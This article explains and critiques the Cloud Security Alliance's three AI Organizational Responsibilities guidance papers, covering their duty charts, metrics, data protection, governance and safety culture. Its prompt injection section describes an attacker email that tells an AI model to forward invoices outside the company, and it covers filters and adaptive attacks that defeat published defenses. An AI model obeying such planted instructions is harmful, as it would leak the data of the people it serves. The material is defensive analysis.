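# The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Organizational Responsibilities papers

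## What the papers are and how each duty is set out

The AI Organizational Responsibilities papers are three voluntary guidance documents on what an organization should do when it builds or uses artificial intelligence, and who in the organization should do it. The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a not-for-profit industry body, published them between May 2024 and January 2025. They cover the protection of training data and models, risk management, staff training, supplier vetting, and AI tools that employees use without permission.

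The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) began in 2009 as an organization for the security of cloud computing, which means renting computing power and software over the internet. It publishes guidance, trains and certifies security professionals, and keeps a public registry with more than 3,400 security assessments of cloud providers, according to its *AI Safety Initiative* page. Industry volunteers write the guidance in working groups, a process that CSA's *CSA Research* page describes as "vendor-neutral and consensus driven".

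In December 2023 the Cloud Security Alliance (2023) launched an AI Safety Initiative in partnership with Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. It had more than 1,500 participants and four working groups, one of which, the AI Organizational Responsibilities Working Group, wrote these papers. Anyone could join. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Organizational Responsibilities* page, the group's remit was to define the roles within security teams as AI changes their work. This is narrower than the group's name suggests, and probably explains why so much of the guidance is security engineering.

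The group's four co-chairs included both sellers and buyers in the AI market. Ken Huang runs DistributedApps.ai, a firm that sells training and consulting on generative AI security. The Cloud Security Alliance (2024) introduced the others in a blog post: Nick Hamilton, head of governance, risk and compliance at OpenAI; Sean Wright, chief information security officer (CISO) of the payments company AvidXchange; and Chris Kirschke, who handled generative AI security at the grocery chain Albertsons. Ken Huang and Jerry Huang, an engineering fellow at the venture capital firm Kleiner Perkins, led the writing of the first paper, and 47 people reviewed it. The presence of AI vendors matters because the first paper also proposes how to split security work between AI platform providers and their customers.

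*AI Organizational Responsibilities* (Huang and Huang, 2024) is mainly for CISOs, the executives in charge of information security. Huang and Huang expect most of the duties to pass from the CISO to the chief AI officer, a newer post, "in the near future". They also list engineers, other executives, regulators, investors and the general public as intended readers. An investor would probably have little use for an entry on hardening an operating system, and in practice the paper is useful to people who run security or compliance programs.

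The papers use the words "responsibilities" and "obligations", but CSA has no power to impose any. A duty in the papers is compulsory only where a law, such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), requires it. An organization that wants an outside assessment of its AI security would use the AI Controls Matrix, CSA's later catalogue of controls, rather than these papers.

### Three papers and two different "series"

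The first paper, *Core Security Responsibilities*, came out on May 5, 2024. Its three areas are data protection, model security and vulnerability management (finding and fixing weaknesses before an attacker uses them).

The second paper, *Governance, Risk Management, Compliance and Cultural Aspects*, followed on October 21, 2024. It covers four areas: risk management, governance and compliance, safety culture and training, and the prevention of "shadow AI" (the use of AI tools without the organization's approval or knowledge).

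CSA released the third paper, *AI Tools and Applications*, on January 28, 2025. Ken Huang was again a lead author, this time with Michael Roza. According to the Cloud Security Alliance (2025), it covers three areas: the security of applications that use large language models, supplier management, and various operational questions, such as how employees may use generative AI and how a security operations center (the team that watches for attacks) can use it.

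The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) has placed the first paper in two different series. On May 6, 2024, the Cloud Security Alliance (2024) announced it as part of a "three-part series" with *AI Resilience*, on a benchmarking model for AI safety, and *Principles to Practice*, on the regulatory landscape. Those two papers came out the same day, but neither is described here. Five months later, in the introduction to the second paper, Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Organizational Responsibilities* (2024), the working group called that paper the "second installment" of a series on organizational responsibilities. The third paper's release page, Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Organizational Responsibilities* (2025), uses the same numbering. But the first paper's release page, Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Organizational Responsibilities* (2024), still calls the papers on resilience and regulation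 "the other two publications in this series".

A Chinese website hosts a full English copy of the first paper, labelled "working draft". It has the same three areas and six headings per duty as CSA's release page, but individual figures or role assignments may have changed before release.

A Korean translation of the first paper, made by local chapters and volunteers, appeared on September 24, 2024, and seems to be the only translation. The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) warns on its *AI Organizational Responsibilities* (2024) page for the translation that it falls outside CSA's normal research process. In its announcements, CSA names no organization that has put the papers into practice. The co-chairs' employers are the obvious candidates, but in their published remarks, none of the co-chairs mentions using the guidance at work.

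### What came after the third paper

No fourth paper or revised edition seems to have followed. In October 2024 the Cloud Security Alliance (2024) promised further papers on AI applications, supply chain integrity and "mitigation of misuses". The third paper covers applications and suppliers. Misuse is not one of its three areas, although it does discuss prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into the material a model reads. The series therefore seems to lack the promised guidance on misuse.

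The working group still had meetings on its calendar in June 2025, but by October 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) listed it as "currently inactive" on its *Research Working Groups* page. Two people from the group, Ken Huang and Chris Kirschke, are among the co-chairs named on CSA's *AI Safety Working Group* page. Judging by its title, one of that group's recent publications, *Designing the AI-First Security Organization*, seems the closest to a successor, but CSA does not present it as one.

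CSA's own attention has moved to AI agents, programs that take actions on a user's behalf with little supervision. In March 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) launched the CSAI Foundation, a separate non-profit for AI security and safety, as the next stage of the AI Safety Initiative. The foundation's stated mission for the year is "Securing the Agentic Control Plane", which in plainer words means governing who an agent is, what it may do and how anyone can check on it. It started with six programs:

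- monitoring of risks from agents
- best practices for deploying them
- education and credentials
- a forum for executives
- certification
- longer-range projects

By August 2026 the CSAI Foundation had added a seventh, a center on AI resilience founded with the data security company Rubrik. The foundation is also working on catastrophic risk. Cloud Security Alliance's *CSAI Foundation Announces Key Milestones to Secure the Agentic Control Plane* (2026) reports the launch of a catastrophic risk annex to CSA's certification scheme for AI. CSA had earlier described the annex as a basis for pilot audits of the most advanced models. The three papers started with a quite different question, which was who in an ordinary company is responsible for what.

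### RACI

The papers use a RACI chart, a project management tool, to show who is involved in each duty and how. Whoever is Responsible does the work, and whoever is Accountable answers for the result. People who are Consulted give advice before the work is finished, and people who are Informed hear about it. For example, if a bank has to test its customer chatbot every month, the testers would be Responsible, the head of the product Accountable, the lawyers Consulted, and the branch staff Informed.

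Project managers usually add a rule that several people may be Responsible for a task, but exactly one should be Accountable. Otherwise, two executives could both be Accountable for the chatbot test, and each could blame the other if nobody ran it.

In its entries on training data and on access to models, the first paper follows this rule by naming one accountable party per entry, but that party is not always one person. For data minimization, the practice of collecting no more data than a purpose needs, Huang and Huang make a Data Governance Board accountable. The board's members can still blame one another, which the rule is meant to prevent. The second paper has a clearer gap under threat modeling, the systematic search for ways to attack a system, where the RACI item is only an instruction to designate key personnel and names no one.

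### The six headings

The papers discuss each duty under six headings, of which RACI is the second. The first, the evaluation criterion, is how an organization should judge whether it meets the duty. Huang and Huang want the criteria to be quantitative where possible, such as how often a system makes mistakes or whether it leaks sensitive data. The third, the implementation strategy, is a short statement or list of what to do. The fourth, monitoring and reporting, covers the alerts, logs, audits and regular reports that show whether what the organization put in place still works a year later.

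The fifth heading, access control, covers who may open, change or run the training data, the model, and the tools that put a new version into service. It is easy to confuse with RACI because both list people, but RACI covers who does the work and who answers for it. For example, a lawyer whom the RACI chart marks as Consulted on a model may have no reason to log in to it.

The sixth heading covers outside standards relevant to the duty. It is called "foundational guardrails" in the first paper and "applicable frameworks and regulations" in the second. Both papers list voluntary documents together with binding law. For example, the first paper's general list includes the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the GDPR, which carries fines. The heading doesn't show which items are binding, so a reader without legal training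 could take the whole list as optional or as compulsory.

Not every entry follows the full template. In the draft text, the first entry, on the authenticity of data and people's consent to its use, stops after monitoring and doesn't cover access control or standards.

### One entry in full: rate limiting

Section 2.1.2 of the first paper has all six headings and is short enough to go through in full. It covers rate limiting, which caps how many requests a user or system can send to a model in a given time. For example, a company might allow each customer 60 questions a minute and refuse any more. Huang and Huang give three purposes: managing the load on the model, preventing abuse, and sharing capacity fairly. By abuse they mainly mean denial-of-service attacks, in which someone floods a system with requests until it stops working for everybody else.

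| Heading | What the entry contains |
|---|---|
| Evaluation criterion | Less downtime from denial-of-service attacks, including attacks from many machines at once |
| RACI | Responsible: platform support team. Accountable: solution owner. Consulted: data scientist, risk management team. Informed: users of the model |
| Implementation strategy | Enforce rate limits on the model's interfaces to stop overuse or abuse |
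| Monitoring and reporting | Track usage patterns and adjust the limits to fit |
| Access control | Set limits user by user |
| Standards | The entry on model denial of service in a list of top risks for language model applications from OWASP, a software security non-profit |

The advice to adjust rate limits to observed usage is sound, since a cap that suits a pilot with 50 users will be too low for a product with 50,000. Limits per user also make sense, because under a shared cap one heavy user can shut out the rest. The implementation strategy, however, only restates that an organization should limit rates. A security engineer would still need to find out what limit to start with, whether to count requests or the amount of text processed, and what a customer should see on reaching the cap.

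The evaluation criterion is a weak test of rate limiting. It sets no target, period or baseline, so "reduced" downtime could mean less than last month or less than there would have been without limits. Downtime also depends on whether anyone attacks, so a company with no rate limits that nobody attacks could record less downtime than a company with careful limits that a determined attacker targets. The criterion also misses model theft, in which an attacker copies a model by sending it many questions and training a rival on the answers, because this need not interrupt the service. Huang and Huang recommend rate limiting against this kind of theft in a table of risks near the start of the paper, but their criterion would not detect it.

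The RACI line is also odd, because it includes neither the CISO nor any security team, even though rate limiting is here mostly a defense against attack. The accountable party is the "solution owner", presumably whoever runs the product that contains the model. The choice is defensible, since a tight limit annoys paying customers and the product's owner has to weigh that annoyance against the risk. However, the paper doesn't give this reason or define "solution owner".

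### The role tables and the "for reference only" caveat

The role tables, which come before the duties, should define the parties named in them. The first paper has four tables, for management, governance, technical security, and operations, which describe 39 roles in a sentence or two each. Of the five parties in the rate-limiting entry, only the data scientist has a close match, "Data Science Teams". The tables omit the solution owner, the platform support team, the risk management team, and the users of the model. They also list both an "IT Ops Team" and an "IT Operations Team", with nearly the same job.

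How much this matters depends on how literally readers take the assignments of roles and teams, which are offered "for reference only". Organizations are advised to settle their duties first, then decide which roles fit them, and then pick teams to fill the roles. Hamilton likewise described the RACI model as a starting point. This is reasonable for guidance meant to suit every industry and size of company, and few firms have 39 separate AI roles to fill anyway. But the most concrete part of each entry, the name next to "Accountable", is therefore a suggestion that readers are expected to change.

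The second paper repeats the caveat almost word for word and revises the tables. It removes the chief architect and adds a chief product officer and an auditor for governance, risk and compliance. There are still 39 rows, and some still overlap. For example, "Legal Team" and "Legal and Compliance Departments" have separate rows, so a company with a single lawyer would have to merge them before using the tables.

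## Security duties for data, models and applications, and how they are measured

The first paper contains 35 duties: five for training data, 24 for models, and six for finding and fixing weaknesses. The model duties cover a model's life cycle, from controlling logins to retiring the model.

| Group | Duties | What the criteria mostly count |
|---|---|---|
| Training data (5) | Authenticity and consent; anonymization; data minimization; access; encryption | Share of data checked or encrypted, cuts in personal data, unauthorized access |
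| Access to models (3) | Login and permissions; rate limiting; access at each stage of a model's life | Share of models covered, downtime |
| Runtime environment (5) | Hardware; network; operating system; containers; cloud | Share of systems that comply |
| Code and infrastructure (4) | Code integrity; version control; code signing; infrastructure defined in code | Share of code or infrastructure covered |
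| Development pipeline (4) | Code scans; robustness tests; checks at each stage; monitoring of automation scripts | Share scanned, tested or monitored |
| Model governance (4) | Risk assessment; business approval; monitoring; verification of new models | Share of models assessed, approved or verified |
| Deployment (4) | Canary releases; blue-green deployment; rollback; decommissioning | Success, speed, downtime |
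| Vulnerability management (6) | Asset inventory; scanning; prioritization; tracking of fixes; exceptions; reporting | Share of assets scanned, flaws fixed, time to fix |

Huang and Huang describe their evaluation criteria as "quantifiable", but only eight of the 35 entries set a numerical target, and six of those targets are 100%. Most of the others specify what to count and leave the target to the organization. A few describe things that would be hard to count, such as the "smoothness of transitions" between two versions of a model.

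### Training data

The first duty is to check that training data is genuine and that nobody has tampered with it. A company can trace where each record came from and look for records that don't fit the pattern. The target is to audit 100% of the data over a set period.

In the same entry, Huang and Huang wrongly state that the GDPR requires organizations to obtain explicit consent before they collect or process personal data. Consent is only one of the six legal bases in Article 6. The others are a contract with the person, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a task in the public interest, and the organization's own legitimate interests, provided the person's interests don't override them. Explicit consent matters mainly for sensitive data such as health records, and even then Article 9 allows alternatives.

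A bank that wanted to train a fraud detector on its customers' payments would more naturally rely on legitimate interests than on consent, since the regulation's preamble gives fraud prevention as an example. Following the paper could be an expensive mistake, because the bank would have to ask every customer first and fraudsters would presumably refuse. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national regulators, accepted that legitimate interests can also justify training an AI model, if the developer needs the data and has weighed the effect on the people it describes.

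Anonymization permanently removes whatever identifies a person. Pseudonymization replaces it with a code. For example, a hospital's training data might refer to "patient 4471" while a separate table links that code to a name. Anyone with both the data and the table can re-identify the patient, so Huang and Huang call for restricting access to re-identification tools.

Quasi-identifiers are harder to handle than names and card numbers. They are details, such as postcode, birth date and sex, that many people share but that can single a person out when combined. Huang and Huang warn that someone could use them to match anonymized medical records to a public voter list. Latanya Sweeney estimated in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (2000) that five-digit ZIP code, birth date and sex were probably enough to identify 87% of the US population uniquely. Philippe Golle (2006), using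 a later census, put the figure at 63%.

This makes the paper's target, a 99% reduction in "identifiable personal data", much weaker than it looks. If the target refers to records, a hospital with a million patient records could leave 10,000 patients fully identifiable. If it refers to identifying details, the hospital could delete names, addresses and insurance numbers, keep ZIP codes, birth dates and sexes, and believe it had nearly met the target. On Golle's lower figure, about 630,000 patients would still have a unique combination of the three details it kept.

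Better measures are available, and Huang and Huang list several of the techniques behind them as ways to carry out the duty:

- k-anonymity: every combination of quasi-identifiers in the data belongs to at least k people. With k = 5, anyone searching for a particular 47-year-old woman in a given postcode finds at least five candidates.
- l-diversity: each such group also contains at least l different values of the sensitive detail. Otherwise, if all five women have diabetes, the searcher learns the diagnosis without knowing which record is whose.
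- t-closeness: the spread of sensitive values in each group differs from the spread in the whole dataset by no more than t.
- Differential privacy: random noise in a calculation hides whether any one person's record was in the data.

Differential privacy has an exact definition. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ by one person's record, and let M be the noisy calculation. For any set of possible results S,

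Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

A smaller ε gives stronger protection. At ε = 0.1, one person's record can change the probability of any result by a factor of about 1.1 at most. At ε = 5, the factor is about 148, which guarantees very little. The paper's criterion doesn't use a minimum k or a maximum ε, though an organization could set either for itself and an auditor could check it.

The criterion for data minimization is "at least a good percentage decrease" in non-essential data. A company that had hoarded data for years could do much better on this measure than one that never collected much and so has little to cut.

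The target for access to data is "less than 0.5% unauthorized data access incidents yearly", with no indication of what the 0.5% is a percentage of. If it means accesses, a company where records are opened 10 million times a year could have almost 50,000 violations and still pass. If it means employees, a company with 400 employees could have at most one offender. Neither reading accounts for how much data is taken, so an intruder who copies the whole database at once might count as a single incident.

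The last data duty is to encrypt all data, whether stored or in transit, with 256-bit AES (a standard cipher) or something stronger. This is the clearest target in the paper, but it is incomplete, because a company could meet it in full while keeping the key in the same folder as the data.

### Models, from access to retirement

Much of the model security material is ordinary IT security applied to systems that run models. The runtime duties include isolating AI systems from the rest of the network, removing software the operating system doesn't need, and using processors with sealed-off areas for sensitive calculations. The code duties include signing approved code cryptographically so that anyone can detect later changes.

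Some of the criteria count activity that has little to do with security. One measure for version control is how often programmers save changes, but programmers who save hourly can still write bad code. For business approval, Huang and Huang suggest tracking the percentage of models approved for deployment. A committee that approved everything would score 100%, but they also suggest tracking adherence to the approval guidelines.

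Robustness testing is more specific to AI. Testers decide what an attacker might want, such as a wrong answer or private training data, and craft inputs to get it. For example, they might alter a few pixels in a photograph of a stop sign and see whether a car's vision system still recognizes it. They record how often the attack works, and developers can then retrain the model on the inputs that fooled it and test again.

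Huang and Huang measure this duty by the percentage of models tested and the frequency of the tests. Both metrics cover how much testing is done but leave out the results. Suppose company A tests all 20 of its models every quarter and 15 fail. Company B tests ten of its 20, and all ten withstand the attacks. On the first metric, company A scores 100% and company B 50%, even though company A is knowingly running 15 models that an attacker can fool. This is strange, because the paper's introduction recommends measuring "how well the system handles attacks".

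Some CSA sources do describe ways to measure results. Cloud Security Alliance Greater China's page on its AI security working group, *AI安全工作组*, describes a method for testing language models that scores the attack success rate, the share of attacks that work. CSA's second paper, in the Chinese edition from CSA Greater China (2025), suggests measuring a model's accuracy on adversarial inputs when a company simulates attacks.

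There is still a decent case for coverage measures. An auditor can check them against a list of models and a folder of test reports, without rerunning any attacks. They also mean the same thing in any industry, whereas a failure rate that is fine for a film recommender would be alarming in a system that approves payments. Result measures are also easier to game, since a team can improve its score by choosing weak attacks. (The testing method on the Greater China page partly deals with this by sorting attacks into four classes, from random attempts to "white-box" attacks, in which the attacker can see inside the model.) So coverage seems a reasonable minimum for guidance this general. But a company that has tested its models already knows how many failed, and could report that number too with very little extra work.

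### Staged release and rollback

The deployment duties limit the damage when a model passes every test but still goes wrong with real customers. In a canary release, a company gives the new model to a small group of users and watches what happens before extending it to everyone. In a blue-green deployment, it runs the old and new models in two identical production environments and switches users to the new one, so it can switch them back if the new model goes wrong. Rollback is the ability to return to an earlier version, and Huang and Huang measure it by how quickly it works and how often it succeeds.

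The papers don't discuss how large a canary release should be, which matters a lot for rare failures. Suppose a new model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 requests. If the canary group sends 5,000 requests, the chance of seeing at least one such answer is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^5,000, or about 39%. To have a 95% chance, the company would need about 30,000 requests. A canary release that reveals no problems is therefore weak evidence of safety unless it handled enough traffic. The "success rate" criterion is also ambiguous, because a canary release that exposes a bad model has worked as intended but might count against the rate.

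Rollback restores the old model but does not undo what the new one did, so a lender that rolls back a faulty credit model still has to find the applicants that model wrongly refused.

The final deployment duty is to retire old models and the data they used safely. The draft's introduction to the deployment duties also mentions a duty on authorizing deployments, but the draft has no entry for it, and the numbering skips from 2.6.2 to 2.6.4.

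### The asset inventory and the fixing of flaws

The asset inventory lists every model, dataset, interface, software library and supporting tool in a company's AI systems. It may be a model registry or a set of "cards" that describe each model and dataset. When researchers announce a flaw in a popular library, the company can look up which of its models use it. Huang and Huang recommend automated tools to track changes and periodic audits to catch what the tools miss.

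The paper measures an inventory by its completeness and how regularly the company updates it. Completeness is hard to measure from the inventory itself, since a forgotten model is missing from the list and from any count based on it. This also affects the paper's coverage measures. A company that has 50 models, lists 40 and tests all 40 will report 100% coverage when the true figure is 80%. A sensible check is to compare the inventory with records compiled for another purpose, such as cloud computing bills.

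Scanning follows the inventory and is measured by the percentage of assets scanned and the frequency of scans. The next duty is risk-based prioritization, which means fixing the most dangerous flaws first, and its formula is the worst in the paper. Huang and Huang divide the number of high-risk flaws fixed by the total number of flaws found, and say that a high percentage indicates good prioritization.

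| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| All flaws found | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| High-risk flaws found | 20 | 500 |
| High-risk flaws fixed | 20 | 100 |
| Score under the paper's formula | 2% | 10% |
| Share of high-risk flaws fixed | 100% | 20% |

Company A has done everything the duty requires but scores 2%, while Company B has left 400 high-risk flaws open and scores 10%. Company A could lower its score further by scanning more carefully, because every minor flaw it found would increase the denominator. Dividing by the number of high-risk flaws instead would fix this.

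The measures for tracking fixes are better: the time taken to fix flaws, compared with the company's own deadlines, and the percentage resolved. They work best together, because a team that fixed the easy flaws in a day and ignored the rest would have an excellent average time, but its percentage resolved would reflect the flaws it ignored.

The remaining duties cover reports to executives and exceptions to security rules, such as an old system that can't be updated. Huang and Huang want companies to keep exceptions few and to add some other protection for each one. A drawback of counting exceptions is that staff can keep the number low by not reporting them.

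### Applications and prompt injection

The first paper has no entry on prompt injection, probably the best-known security problem of applications built on language models. The third paper covers it, and CSA's summary lists prompt injection defense among that paper's key responsibilities, along with secure coding, output evaluation and access control.

In a prompt injection attack, someone places instructions where a model is likely to trust them. According to *Prompt Injection Attacks*, a page by the cloud security company Wiz, the instructions could be in the user's own message, a web page, a document, the chat history, or the hidden data attached to a file. For example, an attacker might send a company an email telling any AI assistant that reads it to forward the last ten invoices to an outside address. When an employee asks the assistant to summarize the inbox, it receives the employee's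 request and the attacker's text as one stream of words and may follow both.

One defense is a filter that tries to recognize such text. *CourtGuard* (2025) describes one built from several small models that a company can run on its own computers. One of its test sets is a sample of 5,000 attacks from a public collection of more than 460,000. Another consists of harmless messages that contain words typical of attacks, to measure how often the filter blocks messages it should allow.

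When attacks are rare, even an accurate filter can raise far more false alarms than it catches attacks. Suppose a company's assistant reads a million messages a day, of which 100 are attacks, and its filter catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages. Each day, the filter would stop 99 attacks and miss one, but it would also flag about 10,000 harmless messages.

Filters and other defenses also do much worse against attackers who adapt to them. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defenses against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts to get a model to break its safety rules). Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. A company that tests its defenses only against a fixed list of old attacks could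 easily overestimate its security in the same way.

Models have become more resistant to attack. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that attacks on its Claude Opus 4.5 model, working in a web browser, succeeded about 1% of the time, and said that this was still a meaningful risk. That seems right, because an attacker can send thousands of messages at almost no cost, and a thousand attempts at that rate would produce about ten successes.

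Defenses now stop many prompt injection attacks, but a company can't safely assume they will stop all of them. *A Layered Risk and Controls Framework for Prompt Injection* divides an AI coding assistant and its surroundings into ten layers and concludes that no single layer can eliminate the problem. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Designing Prompt Injection Resilient LLMs* treats it as a system design problem. It explains that an injected instruction becomes dangerous when the surrounding software acts on the model's output without checking it, or when the model can reach data that the user should not see.

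The other application duties help with this problem. Secure coding includes treating model output as untrusted input. Output evaluation means checking an answer before anyone relies on it or a program acts on it. In the invoice example, the software could refuse to send attachments outside the company until a person approves. Access control would limit the damage further, since an assistant that can open only one employee's files can't leak the whole finance department's. Huang and Huang similarly want models to respect the access rules of the systems their training data came from.

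Supplier management covers risks that a company can't find by reading its own code. A firm that buys a chatbot also depends on whoever trained the model, collected the data and wrote the libraries, and any of them could introduce a hidden flaw. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* recommend that customers' audit policies cover this whole chain, including their AI provider's own suppliers. A large bank may have the bargaining power to do this, but a firm with 30 employees probably can't inspect a leading AI lab's subcontractors and would have to rely on certificates and the terms of its contract.

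## Governance, safety culture and unapproved AI use

Certificates and contract terms help only with AI that a company knows it has bought. The second paper covers what happens inside the company and lists 26 duties in four parts.

| Part | Duties |
|---|---|
| Risk management (8) | Threat modeling; risk assessment; attack simulation; incident response; operational resilience; audit logs; risk mitigation; data drift |
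| Governance and compliance (8) | Security policies; audit; board reporting; legal mandates; auditable controls; new AI laws; usage policy; model governance |
| Safety culture and training (4) | Role-based education; awareness; responsible AI training; communication and reporting |
| Shadow AI prevention (6) | Inventory; gap analysis; detection of unauthorized systems; access controls; activity monitoring; change control |

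### Finding risks and deciding what to do about them

Threat modeling starts with a diagram of how data moves through a system. An insurer, for instance, might use a model to read photos of damaged cars and suggest a payout. Analysts would draw the photo's path from the customer's phone to the model, the claims database and the payment system. They would mark each trust boundary, where data enters a system the insurer controls from a source it doesn't. Then they would ask what an attacker could do at each boundary, such as upload a doctored photo, and whether anything would stop it. Huang and Huang suggest counting the threats identified, among other measures, but a high count could mean either that the system is dangerous or that the analysts were thorough.

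An attack simulation tests whether such threats would succeed. The paper covers four attacks and rates how likely each one is.

| Attack | What the attacker does | How a company can simulate it | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Plants false records in the training data | Add fabricated or mislabeled records and see what the model learns | Moderate to high |
| Adversarial examples | Crafts inputs that the model misreads | Feed it altered images or text and measure its accuracy | Moderate |
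| Model inversion | Works out private training data from the model's answers | Try to reconstruct faces from a facial recognition system | Low to moderate |
| Model evasion | Disguises an attack so that an AI security tool misses it | Run disguised attacks against a malware detector | Moderate to high |

The likelihood ratings are too general to use as they stand. A shop that rents a ready-made chatbot has no training data of its own to poison, but a company that retrains its spam filter nightly on users' messages gives attackers a new chance every day. The four attacks don't include prompt injection, which a company with a language model would probably want to simulate first.

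The incident response plan should name a team in advance, with lawyers and communications staff as well as engineers. The team detects the problem, isolates the affected system, removes the cause, restores a sound version and studies what happened. Detection depends on knowing what is normal. If a lender's model approves 55% of applicants one day, only someone who knows that it usually approves 30% will notice the change. Recovery can be harder with a model than with an ordinary server. A company that discovers poisoned training data in June may find it in every backup since February. Huang and Huang recommend restoring from "clean snapshots" and testing the result, but they don't explain how to tell which snapshots are clean.

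Models can also get worse without any attacker, because the world changes and their training data doesn't. This is data drift, and one of the recommended tests for it is the population stability index. Analysts divide the data into groups and calculate

PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) × ln(aᵢ / eᵢ)

where eᵢ is group i's share of the training data and aᵢ is its share of recent data. Suppose 80% of the applicants in a lender's training data were under 40, and now only 50% are. The index is (0.5 − 0.8) × ln(0.5/0.8) + (0.5 − 0.2) × ln(0.5/0.2), or about 0.42. Analysts commonly treat anything above 0.25 as a large shift, though the paper leaves the threshold to each company. Huang and Huang class data poisoning as a kind of drift, but comparing new data with the training data can't reveal poison that was in the training data from the start.

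A company that has found a risk can avoid it, reduce it, transfer it or accept it. For example, a hospital planning a chatbot for patients could avoid one risk by not letting the chatbot discuss drug doses, or reduce it by having a nurse check those answers. It could transfer some of the cost of mistakes to an insurer or, by contract, to the vendor, but this would not protect a patient from taking the wrong dose. It could also accept that the chatbot will sometimes get the visiting hours wrong.

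One measure for this duty is the percentage of risks "successfully avoided, mitigated, transferred, or accepted". Accepting a risk takes no work, so the hospital could score 100% by accepting every risk on its list. Huang and Huang want companies to set criteria for accepting low-impact risks, so a better measure would be how many of the accepted risks met those criteria.

### Policies, audits and the board report

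The paper recommends that every organization have an AI usage policy. The policy should state which uses of AI are allowed, whom to ask for advice, how to report an incident and, where suitable, that violations may lead to discipline. Huang and Huang sensibly ask for plain language and simple examples. A salesperson can follow "don't paste customer names into a public chatbot" more easily than "use AI responsibly". They also suggest surveying employees to check whether they understand the policy, which is more informative than counting how many have clicked to acknowledge it.

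An audit examines whether AI systems and the controls around them work as they should. Auditors start with high-risk systems and look at data quality, performance, bias, explainability, security and legal compliance. They also check who can change or delete a model, and whether the company logs these actions. Internal auditors review the reports from day-to-day monitoring rather than doing the monitoring themselves. This keeps them from judging their own work, but it makes them dependent on those reports. If nobody monitors a hiring model for bias, the auditors will have no bias report to review and would need to treat its absence as a finding.

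The board of directors should approve the company's framework for responsible AI and receive regular reports. The paper includes a sample board report with six metrics.

| Metric | Who reports it | Framework cited |
|---|---|---|
| Share of AI projects with approved governance plans | AI governance committee | EU AI Act |
| Explainability score | AI development team | Google's Secure AI Framework |
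| Number of AI security vulnerabilities | Security analysts | MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI |
| Data anonymization rate | Data privacy officer | GDPR |
| Data minimization rate | Data privacy officer | GDPR |
| Fairness score | Data scientists | OWASP's top ten machine learning risks |

A board would struggle to use this report because the paper gives no formula for the explainability or fairness score, and the frameworks it cites for them are about security. Directors who see only a fairness score of 92 can't tell which kind of fairness it measures, and different formulas can give very different scores. Suppose 50 of 100 loan applicants in one group and 30 of 100 in another would repay, and a model approves exactly those people. The model would get a perfect score based on error rates, because it makes no errors in either group, but a much worse score based on equal approval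 rates, because it approves 50% of one group and 30% of the other.

The sample also lacks a count of incidents and the accuracy figure that Huang and Huang want boards to receive. Directors would learn more from a short list of the serious flaws that are still open, with how long each has been open, than from the number of vulnerabilities alone.

### How the cited laws stand in December 2026

The second paper mentions two AI laws most often, the US executive order of October 2023 and the EU's AI Act. President Trump revoked the executive order on January 20, 2025 (White House, *House Document 119-28*, 2025), three months after the paper came out. The revocation removed no duties for most companies, because the order mainly instructed federal agencies.

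Huang and Huang still call the AI Act "proposed" in several entries, although it had been in force since August 2024. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has since weakened one relevant duty and postponed others.

The weakened duty concerns AI literacy. Article 4 originally required companies that provide or use AI systems to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. Since July 27, 2026, companies only have to take measures to support its development, and they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The stated reason for the change is that the old duty burdened companies, especially smaller ones. A training program like the one in the second paper would be a natural way to comply.

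The postponed duties apply to "deployers" (organizations that use an AI system in their work) of high-risk systems. According to the summary on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, keep logs for at least six months, and report risks and incidents. They must also tell workers about high-risk systems in the workplace. The EU had planned to apply most of the high-risk rules from August 2, 2026. It moved the date to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, because technical standards and national regulators weren't ready. A European company that screens job applicants with AI therefore doesn't have these duties yet, though the GDPR already applies to it.

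### Safety culture

Safety culture and training consists of four duties. Role-based education gives all staff a core course on AI and adds modules for particular jobs. The company first tests what people already know, tries the courses in a few departments, and then extends them to everyone. Awareness building covers clear policies, regular training for employees and contractors, and encouragement to report security concerns. Responsible AI training teaches practices such as checking raw data for bias, judging a model by several metrics, and keeping human judgment in decisions. Communication and reporting keeps managers, customers, investors and the public informed about the company's AI, including any incidents.

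Some of the guidance aims to increase AI use rather than make it safer. Huang and Huang suggest judging the education program partly by gains in productivity and innovation, and setting up alerts for departments "where AI adoption lags". A hospital department might be slow to adopt a diagnostic tool because its doctors have noticed the tool's mistakes, and the alert would flag their caution as a problem.

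The term "safety culture" comes from nuclear power, where it spread after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. The International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisory group defined it in *Safety Culture* (1991) as the characteristics and attitudes, in organizations and individuals, that give safety issues the attention they deserve as an overriding priority. In *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997), the psychologist James Reason argued that organizations learn about danger mainly when staff report mistakes and near misses. Staff will do this only in what Reason called a just culture, where managers punish recklessness but not honest mistakes.

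By that standard, the four duties cover training well but little else. Under communication, "reporting" mostly means what the company tells other people, and the measures include stakeholder satisfaction and media coverage. Reason was more interested in reports going up the organization, such as an engineer admitting they deployed the wrong model. Huang and Huang recommend a system for employees to report ethical problems, but they don't explain how managers should treat people who report their own mistakes. They also allow discipline under the usage policy and want awareness metrics in performance reviews, so the engineer might reasonably decide not to report the mistake.

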